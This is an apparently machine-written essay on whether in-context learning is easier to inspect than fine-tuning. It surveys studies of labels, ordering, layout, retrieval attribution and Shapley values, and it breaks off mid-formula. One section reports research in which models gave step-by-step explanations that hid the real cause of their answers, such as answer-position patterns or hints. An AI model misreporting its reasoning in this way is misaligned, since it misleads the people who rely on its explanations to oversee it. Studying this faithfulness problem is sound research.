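# Whether In-Context Learning Is Easier to Inspect Than Fine-Tuning

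## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. A developer can adapt the model to a particular job by changing either one. In-context learning puts examples or instructions in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the job.

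Researchers and vendors often describe in-context learning as more transparent than fine-tuning because people can read the examples in a prompt but can't read a change to billions of numbers. Part of this is clearly true, but how far it supports the claim depends on what an inspector wants to find out and what the comparison holds fixed.

### One small task, taught twice

Suppose the task is to mark sentences about pleasant experiences "foo" and sentences about unpleasant ones "bar". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study prompts of this kind, with up to twelve worked examples followed by a new sentence for the model to label:

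```
The heating failed and nobody picked up the phone -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
(ten more lines)
The room smelled of damp ->
```

Each complete line is a demonstration, an input and its answer. The unfinished line at the end is the query, and a capable model continues it with "bar". The labels are deliberately odd. Ordinary text does not link "foo" to pleasantness, so the model has to infer the link from the twelve lines.

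*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Its prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure with a formula, in which a model M gives each candidate answer y a score f_M(y, C, x). C is the set of demonstrations (with an instruction, if there is one) and x is the query. The answer is the candidate with the highest score. In the example, C is the twelve lines, x is the sentence about the damp room, and the candidates are "foo" and "bar".

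To fine-tune instead, the developer uses the same twelve lines as training data. Given only "We laughed all the way home ->", the model assigns some probability p to "foo". The training program computes the loss, −log p, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. It goes through the examples repeatedly. Afterwards, the prompt needs only the query, and the answer is the candidate y that maximises f_M′(y, x), where M′ is the retrained model. The formula no longer includes C, and whatever training kept of it is now in M′.

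Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, BA, to each weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the rank of the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA addition has 128,000. Gao and Gao trained two rank-16 LoRA adapters on the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B. Their training prompts contained demonstrations, so in-context learning and fine-tuning are easy to combine.

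Twelve fixed lines are enough for a toy task, but a developer with fifty thousand labelled sentences has to choose among them. Developers usually leave that choice to a retriever, which picks demonstrations for each query. In the simplest version, a separate model turns every sentence into a vector, and the retriever takes the sentences whose vectors are nearest to the query's. A query about a damp room would tend to retrieve other complaints about rooms. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, describe retrievers that also select for variety, and others that developers train to choose demonstrations, which adds another set of weights that affects the answer.

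Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applies the same method to documents. The system splits them into chunks and stores a vector for each. For each question, it retrieves the closest chunks and adds them to the prompt. Unlike demonstrations, which are worked answers, the chunks supply facts or rules, but in both cases the model adapts to text that a person could read.

### The parts of a transformer

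Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. Each layer in turn adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one position.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector (unrelated to the query sentence) at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can look back to. It compares the query vector with every key, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds the values, mixed in those proportions, to the current position's residual stream. The MLP processes each position's vector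 separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

When the model labels the damp room, information from the twelve demonstrations can reach the last position only through attention heads. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers, and reading the prompt does not show which of them carried that information.

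Activation patching can show which activations affect the model's answer. The experimenter prepares two prompts that are identical except that the labels "foo" and "bar" are swapped throughout the second, which reverses the correct answer. She runs the second prompt and saves one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position. She then runs the first prompt, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards the other label, that activation carries some of the difference between the prompts. Gao and Gao measure the shift by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

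Gao and Gao point out that copying the keys and values at all the label tokens, in every layer, must reproduce the whole flip in any transformer, so only narrower patches are informative. They also use knockouts, which replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to see how the model's behavior changes. Random heads and random directions serve as controls. These methods all work on a fine-tuned model too, if the experimenter can access its internals.

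### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the claim, by Dong and colleagues, is careful. They write that in-context learning "provides an interpretable interface to communicate with LLMs" because demonstrations are in natural language. The practical benefit, they say, is that people can put their knowledge into the model by changing the demonstrations. They also say in their introduction that the working mechanism of in-context learning "remains unclear". For the remark about the interface, they cite Brown and colleagues, who list among GPT-3's limitations that "its decisions are not easily interpretable".

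Later writers tended to drop the word "interface". According to *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), in-context learning simplifies communication with models and makes them "more interpretable", which treats interpretability as a property of the model. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, credit retrieval with "high interpretability" when comparing it with fine-tuning, but the evaluations they cite there concern performance on knowledge-intensive tasks. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) based LLM Systems from PDFs*, go furthest, contrasting the "black box" answers of ordinary trained models with the "glass-box" models that retrieval creates. Their reason is that a retrieval system can link its output to sources.

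Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, make the same case for a particular product. They work at Contextual AI, a company that builds retrieval systems, and their classifier labels posts using passages it retrieves from a written hate-speech policy. They call this approach "inherently explainable" and the passages a "precise ante-hoc explanation". Their experiments measure whether the labels are right, and they leave evaluating the explanations to future work.

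The claim has since spread to agents, systems in which a language model acts through tools over many steps and keeps notes between sessions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, prefer contexts to weights partly because contexts are "interpretable and explainable for users and developers". Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls notes kept as text in the prompt "fully transparent", though space for them is limited. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes memory held in weights as compact but "difficult to audit and delete".

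The strongest version of the claim has two premises, that the text in the prompt is the whole of the adaptation and that a person can read it. The conclusion is that a person can see what the model has learned and why it answered as it did, and that a fine-tuned model allows nothing comparable. Both premises are true of a plain foo/bar prompt, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

### What an inspector may want to know

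"Inspect" can mean three different things: finding out what the model received, which parts of that input its answer depended on, or how it computed the answer.

For the foo/bar prompt, the model received thirteen lines of text and nothing else. Commercial products can hide some of a model's input from users. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited what commercial assistants remember about their users. In the plainest condition, the memory pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika showed 39.8%, 25.3% and 38.6% of the total, and those of Gemini and Copilot showed nothing. This problem comes from the products, and a developer who logs the full prompt does not have it.

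Dependence is harder to test, because a line can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. The obvious test is to delete a line and see whether the answer changes, but with six pleasant and six unpleasant examples, the model may well answer "bar" whichever single line is missing, even though it could not answer if all of them were missing. The answer also doesn't always depend on what a reader would expect. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the labels with random ones barely hurt accuracy on a range of tasks. People who build these systems know that a model may not use everything in its prompt. *MemoSync* (2026) presents a tool that manages a coding agent's notes and, after each run, gives every note it had put in the prompt one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it did not apply, or it had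 no visible effect. The verdicts come from a separate branch of the agent's own conversation, which reviews the exchange. They are therefore a model's assessment of a model, which can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching what caused the output. Researchers have had to develop separate attribution methods to identify those causes, including *DETAIL* (2024), which scores each demonstration's influence on the answer.

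With retrieval, an explanation has to cover both why the retriever fetched one passage over another and why the model generated its output. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as two problems.

The policy classifier of Willats and colleagues shows that reading a policy can mislead people about how a system will behave. When they removed furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters, from the policy's list of protected groups, the system correctly allowed 99% of the test sentences about furries. But its detection of hateful sentences about Trump voters, who were still on the list, fell from 94% to 86%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terminology in the policy caused the drop. The edit was in plain English, but I doubt that anyone reading it would have predicted this side effect.

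Even a complete list of the lines that affected the model's answer would not show how the model computed it. Suppose that all six pleasant sentences mention food. The model might label by mood or by topic, and the same six lines would matter either way. The difference shows only when someone submits a sentence about a dreadful meal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, judged that understanding of in-context learning "remains limited". Gao and Gao have since traced the computation for prompts like the foo/bar one in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, but their account does not cover instructions or long-form tasks.

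In Dong and colleagues' formula, the score f_M(y, C, x) for an answer y depends on the demonstrations C, the query x and the model M. An inspector can read C and x, but M consists of billions of weights that nobody fully understands. A different model given the same twelve lines may therefore give a different answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

Fine-tuning data is also text, so a developer who kept the file with the twelve lines can read it just as she would read the prompt, including the coincidence about food. Much of the apparent advantage of prompts comes from comparing a prompt the inspector has with training data she lacks, which is a difference in disclosure. A comparison of the methods has to use the same examples and make them available to the inspector in both cases.

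Some of the advantage remains after this correction. The training file alone does not determine M′. The result also depends on the order of the examples, the number of steps and the size of each step, so the inspector needs a record of those too. *Learning to Remember* recommends provenance records and edit logs for this reason. It is also easier to remove material from a prompt. A deleted line has no effect on the next answer, whereas a fine-tuned model needs retraining or some approximate repair. Zhang and colleagues count this among the benefits of readable contexts. The benefit is smaller for agents that write their own notes because, as Du observes, one bad entry can affect many later ones, and deleting it does not remove them.

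The comparison has to use the same original model in both cases, because its uninterpreted weights process the prompt in one and make up most of M′ in the other. The inspector also needs the same access to both models. If she can patch activations in the prompted model but can only chat with the fine-tuned one, the prompted model will seem more transparent whether or not it is. With full access to both, she can also study the weight change itself, using tools researchers have built for this.

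Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) matched conditions in this way in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, though their aim was to compare performance. They gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same 109 tasks in the same orders, with the same limits on each attempt and the same source of feedback. The model could keep past attempts in its prompt, train a LoRA adapter on them, or do both. The best prompt-only method raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. In the logs, agents with past attempts in the prompt often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the added weight training helped restore those habits. An inspector could have read every retained attempt without foreseeing that agents would skip these steps.

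A test of inspectability could use this design with a different measurement. Experimenters would plant the coincidence about food in the twelve sentences, put the sentences in the prompt of one copy of the model, train another copy on them, and check that both copies label ordinary sentences equally well. They would then give inspectors the twelve sentences and equal access to both copies, and ask them to predict how each copy will label the sentence about the dreadful meal.

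## What reading the examples in a prompt tells an inspector

An inspector who reads a prompt carefully will expect the model to answer in a certain way. Experimenters can test such expectations without looking inside the model, by editing the prompt and running the model again. They have done this with the labels, order and layout of the demonstrations, and with the wording around them. They did not ask people to write down predictions first, but in most cases it is fairly clear what a sensible reader would expect.

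### Random labels

Suppose a prompt holds sixteen film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative" by coin toss, so about half the labels are wrong. A reader would expect the model to learn nothing useful from these examples, and perhaps to do worse than with no examples.

Min and colleagues ran this experiment on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. For each dataset they drew sixteen demonstrations at random, repeated the draw five times, and compared correct labels, random labels and no demonstrations. Their "12 models" are six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each run in two ways. The direct method scores how probable each label is given the review, and the channel method scores how probable the review is given each label. They tested the two largest models, which account for four of the twelve, on only six datasets.

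Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts with no demonstrations. Other edits lowered scores more. Replacing the reviews with sentences from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced the direct method's scores by 5 to 16. With either the inputs or the labels removed, the models did about as well as they did without demonstrations. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The pairing of each review with its label mattered least, though a human reader would study it most closely.

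This is possible because the model already associates a glowing review with the word "positive". It has no such association for "foo", so accuracy could only be at chance if the labels in the foo/bar prompt were random. A reader therefore has to know what the model had learned before it was given the prompt to predict the effect of a wrong label.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large effects. They used the direct method on 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage of correct labels, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against that percentage. The slope was 0.309, so getting half the labels wrong lowers accuracy by about 15 points. On individual datasets the slope ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest was for a hate-speech dataset, on which the model GPT-J scored about 80 points lower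 with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Many of the flat slopes came from tasks the model could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the model's confidence as well as its final answers, because a model can go from 95% sure of the right label to 60% sure without any change in accuracy. When the demonstrations had random labels, the average log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the correct label fell on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, it fell by 0.51, so the typical probability dropped to about 60% of its former value. Random labels did more harm as the number of demonstrations grew, and the harm tended to be greater in larger models. A study that used sixteen demonstrations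 and mostly small models would therefore make labels look less important than they are.

They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to say who wrote each one. Nearly all the models beat chance, which they could do only by learning from the labels in the prompt. This rules out the strongest reading of Min and colleagues' result, that models never learn which labels go with which inputs.

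Labels also matter more when a retriever picks the examples. Min and colleagues chose theirs at random, but *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels hurt performance significantly on almost every dataset tested when the demonstrations resembled the query. A likely reason is that copying the label of a nearly identical example often gives the right answer. Working systems usually retrieve their examples, so a reader who assumes that the labels matter will be right more often than Min and colleagues' 2022 result suggests.

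### Flipped labels

Flipped labels give a reader a clear rule to follow, unlike random labels. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", a reader will expect the model to swap its answers too. A model that is normally right 90% of the time should then be right 10% of the time when scored against the true labels.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on prompts with flipped labels, using sixteen demonstrations for each label. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped examples. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training to follow instructions, never fell below chance. An inspector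 who saw only the prompt could not have told which models would follow the flipped labels.

Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override their earlier training. Kossen and colleagues disagree, because in their tests smaller models partly adopted the flipped labels and large ones never adopted them fully. Even with the context window full, models were less certain of flipped answers than of normal ones, and more demonstrations had stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations.

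Reading the examples works better when the labels have no prior meaning. When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", the larger models lost little accuracy and small models lost much more. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion weights stayed near chance and only the 540-billion version did well. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse. So for a capable model given a foo/bar prompt, the obvious reading of the examples is a fairly good guide to how it will answer ordinary queries.

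Newer open models show the same conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on up to eight flipped demonstrations. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the datasets, in per cent, were:

| Task | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, eight correct | Accuracy, eight flipped | Answers matching the flipped rule |
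| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

A reader who trusted the demonstrations would expect the last column to be near 100. On film reviews, the model's answers split almost evenly between the true label and the flipped one. On news topics, where there are four labels, more than a third of its answers matched neither. In the last row, which is the strangest, eight demonstrations that were all wrong raised accuracy from 41% to 72%, presumably because the model got something from them other than the rule they illustrated.

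The prompts also opened with an ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, which the flipped examples contradict. A person could reasonably follow either the instruction or the examples, and the accuracies show that small models follow neither consistently after eight examples. Krishna Kumar puts most weight on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate can only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

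Given enough examples, a model can learn to follow flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports this for financial news, though the model needed many more demonstrations than it took to adopt a persona. Small models can sometimes do it too. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested picked up flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text, including some models with little more than a billion weights and architectures other than the transformer. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone handled swapped "yes" and "no" answers badly on a task about following directions, and that fine-tuning did significantly better.

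### Prompts in which every label is the same

A retriever that looks for sentences like "The room smelled of damp" may well return twelve complaints, all labelled "bar". The model would answer "bar", and a reader who saw that the query fit the examples would conclude that the model had recognised an unpleasant experience.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Liu gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models had been right on 51% to 86% of such descriptions when the labels were balanced, but with eight "cat" labels they were right on 12% at most, and four of the six got none right. The figures cover only queries whose true label was missing from the demonstrations, since repeating the demonstrated label would have been correct for the others. So twelve "bar" labels might produce the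 answer "bar" whatever the query was, and an inspector could not detect this from the damp room.

The labels don't have to be identical. When Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They treated the nonsense labels as the list of permitted answers, whereas a person might guess that the labels were a mistake and give the sensible answer.

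These were mostly base models, without the further training that makes a chat assistant. The usual chat layout cut the gap to 18 points in one instruction-trained Llama model, so the effect is probably weaker in many products. An inspector can still use the finding, because it is easy to see that all twelve labels are the same, but she has to know from a source other than the prompt that this is a warning sign.

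### The order of the demonstrations

People usually read a list of worked examples as a set, so they expect the same answers if someone shuffles the list.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. The good orders followed no pattern that a reader could have learned. One order that gave 88.7% with a version of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the correlation between the results for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and with 175 billion was only 0.05. The largest model was very stable on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but its standard deviation was 7.3 points when the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences.

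Later measurements found smaller effects. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of up to 27 billion weights and GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. Accuracy varied by an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they replaced it. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The budget did not cover full-size GPT-5 or Claude, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

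A two-point difference in average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed, and an inspector often cares about one answer. Two orderings of the examples that are each right 80% of the time could be wrong on entirely different questions, and would then disagree on 40% of all questions. Published studies of order mostly report accuracy, which can't show how often this happens.

Later examples in a prompt tend to count for more. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of normally labelled demonstrations followed by an equal number with flipped labels, then swapped the order of the two runs. The models' predictions favoured whichever rule came last. Liu found an extreme case in which a single demonstration labelled "dog", placed just before the query and after seven labelled "cat", raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect at the top of the prompt,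 though a reader would have given it the same weight in either place.

### Layout and scoring

The layout of a prompt can change a model's score even when the examples and their order stay the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was about a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different layout.

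*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character between demonstrations. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes model performance as highly sensitive to wording and format. However, one of its most striking figures, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, is for the much older Llama-2-70B-chat.

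Some of this comes from how researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve instruction templates. Under the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma-2 had often given the right answer in a form that the automatic scoring did not accept. Similarly, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that across 140,000 outputs from four models, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer, and some models were far more sensitive than others.

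This is a good objection to the largest numbers, and it probably applies to some of those from Sclar and colleagues, who took the model's answer to be the valid option it ranked highest. But it doesn't remove the problem for an inspector. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with every question asked under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. They present this as a sign of stability, and it is one for comparing models, but for the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. Their templates varied the instructions and the answer format, not the demonstrations, so the figure for a foo/bar prompt could be higher or lower.

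### Wording that misleads a human reader

The evidence so far concerns details a reader would overlook. The claim is harder to defend when the reader notices and understands the text but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models instructions that were irrelevant to the task or actively misleading. For example, they put "Is this a sports news?" above a pair of sentences when the task was to decide whether one followed from the other. The models often learned the task about as well as they did with a sensible instruction. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) takes this result to mean that the content of a prompt is not reliably tied to the computation the model performs. That inference needs some care, because many of the models were also trained on labelled examples, which could teach them the task whatever the instruction said. Still, an instruction that has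 no effect misleads an inspector who takes it to be the reason for the model's behavior.

Khashabi and colleagues (2021) described a problem with continuous prompts that they called "prompt waywardness". A continuous prompt is a series of vectors that a training program tunes and places before the input, where word vectors would normally go. To interpret one, a person can replace each vector with the nearest real word. Khashabi and colleagues showed that a training program can find vectors that perform one task well but translate into a description of a quite different task, which would mislead anyone who relied on the translation. Ordinary demonstrations don't have this weakness, because the inspector reads the same text the model receives. Systems that compress a long prompt into tuned vectors can have it, even when they don't change the model's weights.

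Real text can be opaque as well. Melamed and colleagues (2023) searched for "evil twins" of ordinary prompts. An evil twin is a string of tokens that looks like gibberish to a person but leads the model to produce much the same output as the original prompt. An inspector who saw only the twin could read every character and still be unable to predict the model's output. No developer would write such a string by accident, since finding one takes a deliberate search. Evil twins matter for the argument because they show that a prompt can be the whole of the adaptation, and fully visible, without being readable in any useful sense.

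### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds or thousands of examples, and a prompt of that length is hardly easier to read than a file of fine-tuning data. Five hundred examples of twenty words each come to 10,000 words, or roughly forty minutes of reading. Few people would read them all as carefully as they would read twelve. An inspector would take a sample, search for suspicious words or write a program to count the labels, as she would with the fine-tuning data.

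Her summary of the examples may also leave out what matters. If she checks a large sample and finds that a tenth of the labels are wrong, she can't assume that another prompt with the same error rate will work about as well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared labels that a model had generated with labels that had equally many errors scattered at random. In prompts with many demonstrations, the model-generated labels always gave substantially better results. The paper suggests that this is because they agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the inspector would have to know which errors fit that understanding, and she can't learn this by counting mistakes.

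On classification tasks, the order of the examples matters less as their number grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) confirmed this by putting the same demonstrations in five random orders, but found the opposite for reasoning problems with worked solutions, where extra demonstrations made accuracy vary more from one order to another. This held for both reasoning models and ordinary ones. A reader who takes the examples for an unordered set therefore misses less as a classification prompt gets longer, but more as a prompt of worked solutions does.

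*The Illusion of Replacement* describes a recurring finding that models make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt than of material at the beginning or end. The effect of adding an example can also depend on all the others. In Liu's tests of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven misleading labels out of eight and fell to zero when the eighth was also misleading. Someone judging the examples one at a time would have no reason to single out the eighth.

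### The model's own explanation

If the prompt does not show which examples mattered, an inspector might ask the model. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so she can read that as well. It would show her which examples mattered if it were faithful to how the model reached its answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested this with multiple-choice questions, rearranging the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). Every demonstration was still right, so someone who checked their content would have found nothing wrong and expected normal answers. The models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, shifted towards (A) on new questions, even when (A) was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations justified (A) with facts from the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

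A person who noticed the run of As could have suspected the cause and confirmed it by shuffling the options and seeing the answers change. Reading the explanation would have made her less likely to try, since it offered a plausible reason unrelated to the demonstrations.

Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and the hints were mostly remarks or markings that a model could easily have mentioned, whereas a pattern spread over twelve demonstrations may be harder to put into words. On these figures, an inspector gets a useful lead when a model says it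 followed a hint, but she has almost no grounds for ruling the hint out if the model doesn't mention it.

### What a complete record rules out

Reading prompts is still useful because it can show why a model's answer changed. A foo/bar classifier might label a sentence correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If the weights and settings are the same and the model always picks its most probable answer, the cause must be a difference between the two prompts. The inspector can rule out earlier conversations, a silent update to the model and a forgotten training example. If the logs show that only one of the twelve lines changed, that change is the cause, at least in the sense that putting the old line back will restore Monday's answer.

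The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned model after training, since its weights are then fixed too. The methods differ when the inspector wants to know what the adaptation itself did. If she edits the training file and retrains, she has to work out whether a different answer came from her edit or from chance variation in training. Editing a prompt and rerunning it avoids this problem. Researchers found all the surprises about labels, order and layout this way, after careful reading had failed to reveal them.

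An inspector can't tell from the record which feature of the changed line mattered. Replacing "We laughed all the way home -> foo" with "The soup was wonderful -> foo" changes the topic, length, vocabulary and resemblance to the query at once. If the line comes last, it may also affect the output more than it would higher up. Further edits can separate these possibilities, but there are a great many edits to try. Twelve demonstrations have 4,096 subsets and about 479 million orders, not counting changes to punctuation.

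An inspector who knows from this research how models tend to behave has less to search for. She will look at the last few labels, check that every possible answer appears, and watch for labels that contradict the ordinary meaning of their words. Liu recommends monitoring the variety of labels in retrieved examples for this reason. But the best orders and layouts for one model are often poor for another, so some of what she learns will apply only to the model she learned it on, and she has to test the same prompt again when the model changes.

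## Finding which retrieved examples an answer depended on

When a retriever picks the demonstrations, each query gets its own prompt, so an inspector who wants to explain one answer has to start with the log for that query.

### From the query to the answer

Suppose a retriever searches the developer's fifty thousand labelled sentences for examples to go with the query "The room smelled of damp". It compares the query's vector q with each stored vector d, usually by cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Here it takes the three nearest sentences and, so that the prompt contains both labels, the nearest sentence labelled "foo":

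```
0.91  The hotel room smelled of mould -> bar
0.90  The hotel room smelled of mildew -> bar
0.78  The bathroom ceiling leaked -> bar
0.70  The kitchen smelled of fresh bread -> foo
```

A program puts these four lines in front of the query, and the language model answers "bar". If the log includes the lines and their scores, the inspector knows what the retriever fetched and why it ranked these sentences above the other 49,996. The scores don't explain the model's answer, though, because the retriever calculated them before the language model received anything, and they are not part of the prompt.

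Luo and colleagues define the retriever's goal as choosing demonstrations that make the correct answer most probable, but most of the work they survey uses similarity of language as a stand-in. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, tested how well that stand-in works for retrieving documents. They paired two retrievers with three language models of 7 to 12 billion weights, gave each model ten documents per question, and estimated how much each document contributed to the answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the retriever's top-ranked document was outside the three that contributed most in 77.5% of cases with one pairing, compared with 70% expected by chance. On QAMPARI, where each question has several answers spread over different passages, the figure for the best pairing was 16%. The retriever's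 ranking can therefore be a fair guide to which documents an answer depended on or a useless one, and the inspector can't tell which from the log.

They also broke the similarity scores down by word. Nouns and names made up most of the influential words with one retriever and about half with the other, so a high score may mean little more than that two texts mention the same thing.

### Removing one example at a time

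Leave-one-out attribution turns the deletion of a line into a score. The score of demonstration i is how much the log-probability of the original answer y falls without it:

LOO(i) = log p(y | C, x) − log p(y | C without i, x)

C is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. The inspector runs the shortened prompt and reads off the probability of "bar", without needing the model to write a new answer.

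Suppose this probability is about 90% with all four demonstrations and 5% with none, or −0.1 and −3.0 as log-probabilities. The leaking ceiling demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-probability and the fresh bread one adds 0.4, whichever others are present. The mould and mildew demonstrations are near-duplicates, so either one alone adds 1.9, but the two together add only 2.0.

| Demonstration | Log-probability of "bar" without it | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
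| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mould | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mildew | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Leaking ceiling | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fresh bread | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out ranks mould and mildew last because when either is removed, the other still supports "bar". Removing both would lower the probability of "bar" to about 12%. Such overlap is common among retrieved examples, since two sentences that are both close to the query are often close to each other.

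Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over subsets. Imagine adding the demonstrations one by one and noting how much each raises the log-probability when it arrives. In half of all possible sequences mould arrives before mildew and adds 1.9, and in the other half it arrives later and adds 0.1, so its average is 1.0. The sequences are only a way of doing the sum, and the lines keep their order in the prompt. In general, with v(S) as the answer's log-probability given subset S of n demonstrations, the value of demonstration i is

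φ(i) = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

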